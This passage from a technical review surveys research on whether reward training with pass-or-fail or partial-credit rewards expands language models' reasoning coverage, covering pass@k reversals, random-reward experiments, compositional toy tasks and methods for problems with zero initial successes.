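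This is a serious objection to using pass@k on mathematics tests with short answers. But a judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning 50 times, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of such attempts, there is about a 39% chance that it accepts at least one. A judge may also reject sound but untidy work, which would lower the scores of starting models in particular. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand, which reduces these concerns but doesn't remove them.

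Lucky guesses also can't explain the reversal in programming, because an attempt must pass a whole set of tests. But the evidence from programming is mixed, since Wen and colleagues point to another group's trained model that kept its lead on a newer programming benchmark.

They also offer a theorem to explain why grading only final answers can still improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the other attempts. In a large group, GRPO gives the sound attempts an average score of about +1.46 and the others about −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning. But the theorem treats all sound reasoning as one category. A model could reason soundly more often yet stop using a rare method that only a few problems need, in which case the curves could still cross.

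### Cases where training widened coverage

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had trained models too briefly and on a single subject. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more varied tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, whereas the starting model had produced no correct answers. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also reports drops in pass@k.

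The direction of the change seems to depend on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics tests. But on a puzzle task called BoxNet, which the starting models rarely solved, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The other model, Google's Gemma, also solved more BoxNet puzzles in 1,024 attempts, even though its accuracy per attempt fell. The choice of training problems also mattered, as the Qwen model's coverage on one programming test rose or fell depending on whether its training also included 5,000 programming problems.

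The clearest expansion comes from a more specialized task, turning descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A specification defines exactly which outputs are correct for each valid input. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples, then used it as the starting point for reward training.

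| Attempts per problem | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 84.3% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

The last figure follows from counts that Wang and colleagues report. The reward-trained model solved 289 of 300 problems, including 33 that the starting model did not solve. The starting model solved 257, including 1 that the reward-trained model did not. The reward-trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts per problem than the starting model did with 256.

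However, its reward gave each attempt partial credit for how far it got through a series of checks, rather than a simple pass or fail. The model also practiced repairing failed attempts using error messages or a judge's comments. Wang and colleagues chose partial credit because the starting model succeeded so rarely. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, no attempt passed, but partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones in 88% of those groups. The result is therefore good evidence that reward training can greatly widen practical coverage, but it doesn't show that sparse feedback would have done so.

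It also doesn't prove that the 33 problems were beyond the starting model. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. With 256 failures, the limit is about 1.2%. Training can involve millions of attempts, as in the DeepSeek run, enough to produce thousands of successes at rates that a 1,024-attempt test could easily miss. So no finite sample can support the claim that a starting model would fail however often it tried.

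Conversely, training can widen coverage without adding a new ability. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from 1% to nearly 100%, although training may only have made an existing solution more likely. The reweighting formula from the theory can produce this change.

Cheng and colleagues tried to observe methods directly instead of counting correct answers. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from each version of the Qwen model, then used a language model to group the solutions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the starting model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming problem, for example, every solution from the starting model compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 from the trained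 model used a faster binary search.

Sixteen attempts by the starting model are too few to establish that the trained model discovered binary search. A method that the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts about 44% of the time. Binary search is a standard technique that surely appeared in the model's pretraining data, so at most the trained model learned to use it on a problem where it had rarely done so before.

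### Why training loses rare solutions

The ideal reweighting formula raises the success rate on every problem where that rate is strictly between 0% and 100%, so it can't produce a reversal. Three explanations of the reversal from 2026 instead start from the fact that training on some problems can make a model worse at others.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) represents a model as a mixture of solution methods. Reward training makes the methods with the best average results more likely and, since the probabilities must add up to 1, makes other methods less likely. If each method is the only one that works on some problems, any such shift that raises average accuracy must also make the model less likely to solve at least one problem.

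This alone doesn't make the pass@k curves cross. Liu's proof of a crossing also assumes that the hardest problems can be solved only by methods with below-average results. Training makes those methods rarer, so the starting model overtakes the trained one when k is large enough.

The paper's subtitle claims that every gain in pass@1 has a price in pass@k, which is broader than the theorem. Liu gives a counterexample in which three methods are each the best for one of three problems:

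| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time solves three problems at rates of 96%, 94% and 50%. If it switches entirely to method C, the rates become 96%, 96% and 100%. Accuracy rises and no problem becomes harder, because C works well on all three.

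The framework also assumes that training can change which method the model chooses but can't add a method or improve how well the model carries one out. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement can't widen the range of solvable problems depends heavily on this assumption.

Cheng and colleagues also separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out, but in their theory coverage can rise or fall. Training favors the strategies that worked on similar training problems. This lowers coverage on a new problem if none of the favored strategies works, and raises it if one of them works but the starting model seldom chose it.

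Their theorem gives conditions under which coverage falls or rises, assuming that a model always succeeds once it chooses a valid strategy. For example, pass@1024 must fall by more than 5 points if training removes every valid strategy for at least 10% of problems and the starting model had a success rate above about 0.36% on at least 97.5% of problems. Coverage can rise when many problems start with success rates below about 0.024%, because the starting model will usually miss these in 1,024 attempts and training may make their solutions common. This fits the experiments fairly well, since the starting models already had broad coverage to lose on mathematics tests but had much more to gain on BoxNet.

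The third explanation is that training makes too few attempts at each problem. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), the losses occur mainly on problems that the starting model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Groups of attempts at such problems often contain no success, in which case GRPO gets no training signal from them. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and may make the rare solution even less likely before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

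Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method samples the starting model 8 times on each training problem. If any attempt passes, the model is trained on that problem with ordinary GRPO. If none does, the method penalizes the model for drifting from its starting probabilities on that problem. Over three training runs, this gave higher accuracy and wider coverage than ordinary GRPO.

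Zhou's penalty supports the explanation because it protects only the problems at risk. This selectivity may also help explain why the uniform penalty that Yue and colleagues tried did not preserve coverage, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Zhou's penalty keeps rare solutions available under repeated sampling, but the paper doesn't claim that it teaches new ones.

### Training with random rewards

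Researchers can also probe what a model can already do by training it with rewards that carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Rulin Shao and colleagues first reported that, under some conditions, models reasoned much better after training on rewards that were random or even negatively related to correctness. Some researchers attributed this to test problems that had leaked into the models' original training data, while others looked for a cause in the training algorithm.

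Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect develops as a model learns from text in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. The first stage used mostly web text, and a later stage, called mid-training, added carefully selected and task-focused material. They gave various checkpoints 500 updates of reward training on newly generated school arithmetic problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers, and others gave rewards at random, as if by coin toss.

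At a checkpoint after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of the first stage, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. Pass-or-fail reward can therefore work very well directly after training on web text, but only if the model has trained on enough of it. A checkpoint's accuracy before reward training was a poor predictor of how much it would improve. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

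Just 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged little or no change. The average change also varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last checkpoint of the first stage and the first checkpoint of mid-training on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the mid-training checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. The mid-training checkpoint gained more in both cases, so a lucky set of attempts doesn't explain the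 difference between the two stages.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the large gains must have come from what was already in the weights and the prompts. This is strong evidence that some models have much more ability than their accuracy suggests. Correct rewards still clearly did more than random ones at the end of the first stage. Mao and colleagues also allow that the mechanism may be shallow, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. They didn't measure pass@k, so it is unclear whether the random rewards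 made any problem newly solvable.

### Resampling newly solved problems

Aggregate curves can hide what happened on the problems that a model seems to have learned to solve through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) isolated 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem. It solved an average of 23.5% of them with one attempt, 78% with 8 and all 29 with 64.

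The starting model was therefore already well able to solve the problems, but the way they were selected made this likely. Du and colleagues chose problems that the starting model had failed once, when it wrote the most likely token at every step. A model can easily fail that way on a problem that it solves in a quarter of its sampled attempts. Problems that it had failed hundreds of times would be a harder test.

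Du and colleagues also examined what training changed inside a related model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The features that training strengthened most were mainly connected with arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. They then added these features to the starting model's activity without changing its weights. When answers had to follow a particular format to count as correct, accuracy rose from 5% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% after reward training. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed much less in both cases. Much of the early gain thus came from presenting answers in a form that the checker could read.

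When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The 29 resampled problems came from a different model, so they can't show whether this gain also consisted of solutions the starting model would have found with more attempts.

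## Experiments with skills deliberately given or withheld

Repeated sampling cannot rule out very rare solutions or establish why reward training fails. If training fails on problems that the starting model rarely solves, the low success rate may be the cause, or the problems may be hard to learn for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers can raise or lower one model's chance of solving a problem and then give every version the same reward training, so that differences in the results come from that change. They can also control what a model has had a chance to learn by teaching it invented skills that appear in no existing text, or by training a small model from scratch on data they generated.

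### Raising and lowering the odds of one answer

Clay and colleagues first used a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. They trained one version of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it. They then trained both versions with a reward for any attempt that contained the line. The table gives each version's chance of producing the line before and after this second round of training.

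| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

A model's chance of success before training mattered more than its size. The largest unmodified model never produced the line in 10,000 samples and learned nothing from reward, but it learned perfectly after SFT gave it some initial chance of success. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly, which fits the theory that each success makes the next more likely.

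The second task was an AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and someone who forgets the overlap gets 118.

Clay and colleagues compared pass-or-fail reward with partial credit on this problem. For partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the overlap. Later milestones earned more, and all five earned 0.6. The correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6.

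| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After pass-or-fail reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

They conclude that a reward that is detailed and accurate enough can teach a model behaviour it had a negligible chance of producing. The rise to 92.2% is impressive, but the starting rate of 3.9% was not negligible, since at that rate about 27% of groups of 8 attempts contain a success. Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate on the film line and reached nearly 100% with pass-or-fail reward alone, so it is unclear why training with the same kind of reward stalled at 10.2% here.

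The suppressed model is a better test of the claim, and it never gave the right answer in 128 samples after either kind of training. Its average partial-credit reward did rise to about 0.6, the score for answering 118. Training with partial credit probably helped it relearn most of the derivation, but it stopped at this near miss because the suppression had targeted the correct answer. Suppression also differs from ignorance, because a model trained away from an answer may be harder to train to give that answer than a model that never learned it.

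On the film line, partial credit for getting close to the right spelling raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48% to 48.8%, but the models that started at zero stayed at zero. The experiments are good evidence that partial credit can make a rare success common. They don't show that it can produce success in a model that never succeeds, and on the AIME problem the people who wrote the milestones already knew the solution.

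### Knowing the parts without the whole

A model may fail to solve a problem because it can't perform one of the steps or because it can't put the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring these separately before reward training. The first measurement is whether the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts, and the second is whether it can carry out each step when told which step to take and given the input. Qu uses the success rate on the model's weakest step for the second measurement, since one unreliable step can spoil a whole solution.

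The two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Pass-or-fail reward |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Examples of combined steps, or partial credit, if reward alone finds no successes |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing or unreliable | SFT or further pre-training on the missing steps |

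If a model solves whole problems but fails tests of the individual steps, Qu questions the tests. The model may be using a different method or have memorized the answers.

To test the scheme, Qu invented two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each, and an attempt earned reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

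Qu used SFT to make several versions of three small models. M1 learned only F, while M2 learned both operations but had no training examples that combined them. Further versions of each also trained on 100 or 300 examples of combinations. Every version then received 150 GRPO updates, in three separate runs. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems before and after these updates.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
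|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| M1 + 100 examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| M1 + 300 examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| M2 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| M2 + 100 examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| M2 + 300 examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three M2 models performed F and G almost perfectly as separate tasks, but they solved none of the held-out combinations in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Two of the three then learned nothing from reward.

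Gemma seems to be an exception, but Qu found the reason in its training records. Before reward training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there is about a 64% chance of seeing no successes in the 9,600 attempts of the held-out test. Gemma and the two Qwen models therefore looked identical on that test, even though Gemma had just enough successes for reward training to reinforce.

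The M1 models, which were missing a step, probably failed because SFT on F alone had made them too deterministic to try anything else. A model that replaced the first digit at random would get one application of G right a tenth of the time, so their failure doesn't mean that G is hard to guess.

With 300 examples, the M1 models began to use G correctly inside some combinations, but still almost never did so when asked for G alone. A test of isolated steps can therefore miss a skill that the model has only in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not yet show that testing the steps predicts the effect of reward better than sampling complete solutions does. The steps did matter for SFT, since every M2 model started reward training with higher accuracy than the M1 model given the same number of combination examples.

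The task is also very small. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so 300 examples could have covered them all. The gains from examples may therefore not reflect a general ability to combine operations.

### Rewarding simple combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, offer stronger evidence of a general ability. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeating characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught all 25 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by SFT. They then trained the model with pass-or-fail reward on pairs drawn from only some of the functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing the definitions, and tested it on combinations of the others.

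Rewarding the model for single functions produced about 90% accuracy on single functions, but less than 25% on pairs and almost zero on longer combinations. Rewarding it for pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. On combinations of five, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern on mathematics tests. The lead also shrank with more attempts on the easier combinations, where the starting model often succeeded eventually.

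The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown with SFT but gave it reward training only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number problems was 35%, compared with about 17% for the same model without reward training and 20% for one rewarded only for single functions. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

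Whether the model learned something new depends on what counts as new. The starting model could already solve some pairs given enough attempts, so there were successes to reward. Llama's pre-training text surely included a lot of code with functions inside other functions. A language model classified the errors on three-function problems. Before training on pairs, most failures came from ignoring the combination, and most of the rest from misreading it. Afterward, the trained model never ignored the combination, and its main error was getting a single function wrong. The first stage of SFT used only single functions, so it may have taught the model to ignore combinations, and reward may have partly undone that habit. This would not explain all the results, but it makes them weaker evidence that the model learned a skill the original Llama lacked.

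In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a model from scratch. They invented a grammar in which each letter can expand into certain strings. If b can expand into dff, for example, then dff can contract back to b. During pre-training, the model saw only single expansions and contractions, one after another. During reward training, it received a long string and had to contract it to the letter it came from in at most 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

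Most of the problems of interest needed too many contractions to fit within the limit. The model could solve these only by taking shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then the model can replace bae with a in one move. The pre-training data contained no such moves.

The starting model solved 62.5% of the easiest held-out problems within 1,024 attempts, but none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reward training, it could solve problems from those two groups within 16 attempts, even though it had not trained on either group. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. As training went on, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier, so it was not relying on new lucky guesses.

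Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, keeps the model's own passing attempts and trains on them by SFT. It improved faster at first but soon plateaued, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar gap with strings, where the same method reached only 15% on new pairs. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed attempts. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the passes and five of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the shortcut with the rest of the passing attempt. Under GRPO, each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the shortcut's total is about −1.2 and it becomes less likely.

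This is the clearest case in which training with pass-or-fail reward produced a procedure that was not in the training data. But the procedure compressed steps the model already knew, and the model occasionally solved the easier problems from the start. The token limit also ruled out the ordinary solutions to harder problems. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of them one contraction at a time.

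### What pre-training has to supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied both the pre-training and the difficulty of the rewarded problems. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a test answer as correct only if the reasoning steps were also right.

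On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, because the starting model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It improved both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many. As the model improves, training can move on to harder problems that have come within this range. The dependence on problem difficulty may explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion of coverage on mathematics tests, but not why coverage fell.

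In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the story around the arithmetic, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The model learned arithmetic of all lengths in one setting but saw only two-operation problems in the other. The researchers varied the share of pre-training made up of these two-operation problems. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reward training failed to carry longer reasoning over to the second setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed some experience of basic problems in the new setting, but not of long ones. If the 1% refers to tokens, it amounts to 100 million of them.

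Mid-training, which here meant more next-token prediction on problems near the edge of the model's competence, also helped. With the same total computation, models given mid-training and then reward training scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than models given reward training alone. Some apparent limits of reward training may therefore depend on when developers start it.

Pre-training supplies habits as well as skills. Qu summarizes two studies that bear on this. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues controlled the mixture of pre-training data and found that reward training concentrated a model's answers on patterns that the mixture had established. This held for several algorithms and sizes of model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied four habits:

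- checking one's work
- backtracking from a failed approach
- setting subgoals
- reasoning backwards from the goal

Models that lacked these habits improved less from the same reward training, and further pre-training on text rich in them led to larger gains.

Backtracking lets a model recover from mistakes, which raises its chance of success on many problems at once without adding knowledge about any particular one. A model that cannot backtrack can have the same factual knowledge but far lower coverage. It would be hard to classify such a model as simply having or lacking the knowledge needed to solve a problem.

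Training with rewards can also make a model worse, depending on its existing habits. When Clay and colleagues gave random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems, a Qwen mathematics model improved, but an OLMo model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%. They argue that random rewards strengthen whatever answers a model already favors, which helps only if those answers tend to be correct.

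### When skills do not combine

Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for single functions did not teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), by He, Li and colleagues, reports the same result for operations on data structures. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

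Small errors accumulate over a sequence of operations, and a sequence also produces intermediate states that may never appear in single-operation training. The gap was widest on a task that required the model to work along separate branches and then merge the results. The models performed that task's individual operations almost perfectly, but the performance of the model trained only on those operations quickly fell to near zero on the full task as the task grew longer.

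He and colleagues also tested the model trained on sequences on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills. Some tasks required it to organize points in several dimensions instead of single numbers. Others were stories about clinical appointments or travel between galaxies, which the model had to translate into a formal task. Performance on these tasks improved only modestly, whereas the benefits of training persisted when the researchers changed the shape of a familiar structure. Practice at combining operations therefore seems to help much less when the target task needs an operation that the practice did not include.

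Two earlier studies found similar limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after reward training, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to combine programming skills after starting with a success rate near zero, possibly because the solution to a combined problem could join two familiar pieces of code. On problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, their success rate stayed near zero even after training.

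It is less clear whether reward on combined problems can teach composition when SFT has taught only the parts. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reward training greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the SFT data included two-part chains. It brought no improvement if the SFT data contained no chains, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

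Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further, arguing that the SFT data limits how well a model can compose operations and that reward training cannot raise this limit. In their task, the model sees pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns one into the other, using 119 basic operations. They found that SFT examples of two-step programs helped only if no single operation could produce the same result. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so that example can teach a model to look for a one-step answer. With 250 suitable examples, pass@64 on two-step programs rose from 0% to 33.6%.

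GRPO left two-step accuracy at 0% when it started from a model trained with SFT on single steps only. When the starting model had also seen two-step examples, GRPO added 2.1 points at pass@64 but gave no gain at 256 or more attempts. It did not improve results on three- or four-step programs. Ma and Anand presented this work as a poster at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had not yet released the paper or code, so it deserves less weight than the fuller studies.

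These results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues' Llama model sometimes solved pairs before reward training, while the models of Ma and Anand never solved a two-step problem without two-step examples. In *Select and Improve*, reward training began with problems of at least three parts, where accidental successes should be rarer. These results fit Qu's finding that reward training needs a few complete successes to start from.

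Ma and Anand still disagree with Yuan and colleagues about whether reward on short combinations helps with longer ones, which may be because their tasks differ. A string problem lists the functions in order, so the model only has to carry them out, while a grid problem requires the model to find the program itself. With 119 operations, there are 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million triples, before excluding those that do not fit together. Learning to follow longer instructions may be easier than learning to search a space that grows by a factor of 119 with each step.

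### From toy tasks to real ones

In an artificial task, researchers can list every skill that a solution needs. They can't do this for a mathematical proof or a large program, because people can divide the work in many ways and a model may use a method that nobody thought to test. Even with only two operations, Qu's test of isolated steps missed a skill that the models used in context. On real tasks, it will be much harder to tell whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it couldn't combine the skills it had.

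It is also unclear how far these results depend on model size. Yuan and colleagues' Llama model, among the largest in these reward experiments, has 8 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues' models had only 100 million. A larger model has usually trained on more text and may occasionally solve problems that a smaller one never solves. Gemma's result suggests that much can depend on a handful of such successes. A larger model could therefore learn from the same reward when a smaller one did not, even if reward works the same way in both.

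Some evidence comes from more practical tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reward training led a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify Boolean circuits using valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. In a pilot test by He and colleagues, a model had to call software functions, and training on single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several. Both tasks still have exact checkers and fairly clear steps.

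Almost every success in these experiments recombined operations that a model had already learned from text or examples. The experiment with the M1 models was the closest to a test of whether reward can teach a missing operation. The models failed, but they were trained for only 150 updates, whereas the shortcuts in the grammar experiment took thousands of iterations to spread. Longer training might help a model whose successes are too rare to appear in a short run, though it would not help one that never succeeds.

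## Experiments that start with no successful attempts

If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. If each step were checked separately, the model would need about two tries per step, or 20 in all.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get a similar saving when only the final answer is checked. If the model starts with the first nine steps of a correct solution, half of its attempts at the tenth will pass. Once it has learned the tenth step, it starts with only eight, and about half of its attempts will pass again, because only the ninth step is still uncertain. Working backwards turns one search at odds of 1 in 1,024 into ten searches at even odds. But unlike ordinary reward training, this method needs a complete correct solution.

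Several groups have tried to help models find correct solutions sooner on problems where every sampled attempt had failed. Some add easier problems, partial credit or pieces of solutions, while one uses very little beyond right-or-wrong grades on attempts at the hard problems.

### Easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a task that requires no knowledge of the world. The model sees a list of connections between points, which form several branches running outward from a center, and must write out the path from the center to the end of one branch. On the hard version, with ten branches of length ten, the model never succeeded, even after ordinary reward training.

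Three methods meant for sparse rewards also stayed at zero. VinePPO restarts the model from points partway through an attempt and scores each step by how much it raises the success rate of the restarts. Progress Rewards does much the same, except that a separate model, called a prover, finishes the attempts. Both methods compute credit for individual steps from complete successes, so every step scores zero if no restart ever succeeds. The third method trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety.

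Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the step scores were now nonzero, but the model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained for the scores to be useful. They had written some of the methods' code themselves, so mistakes in it could have caused the failures. However, all the methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

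Adding easier graphs to the training set did work, with no change to the ordinary algorithm. Each mixture contained equal numbers of each kind of graph.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes, to about 85% |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches had length two, it could look up the answer in the list, so it never learned to backtrack. The five-by-five graphs required the same procedure as the hard ones, and a model trained on them alone solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Transfer between problems was therefore enough to produce the first successes.

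Someone still has to know how to make suitable easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, which avoids having to choose one but works only if a suitable level is among them. They tested only one small model on one task, so it is unclear how far their result extends.

In one experiment on competition mathematics, adding easier problems to the training set reduced a model's success on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. After reward training on these problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. Adding 256 easier problems to the training set lowered this to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. They attribute the decline to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model on problems that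 already earn reward while progress on the others stalls.

The two results may be compatible. The same procedure solves graphs of different sizes, whereas an easy competition problem may have little in common with a hard one. When Qu and colleagues also trained a model on just one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. Adding 1,000 easier problems did raise accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.6% to 61.9%, but it didn't help the model with the problems it had been failing.

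### Partial credit

When Clay and colleagues used partial credit on an AIME problem, the model that benefited most already succeeded in 3.9% of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* provides a harder test, using puzzles from DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

The puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers converted the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. In the family they studied most, called HAS, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colors, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

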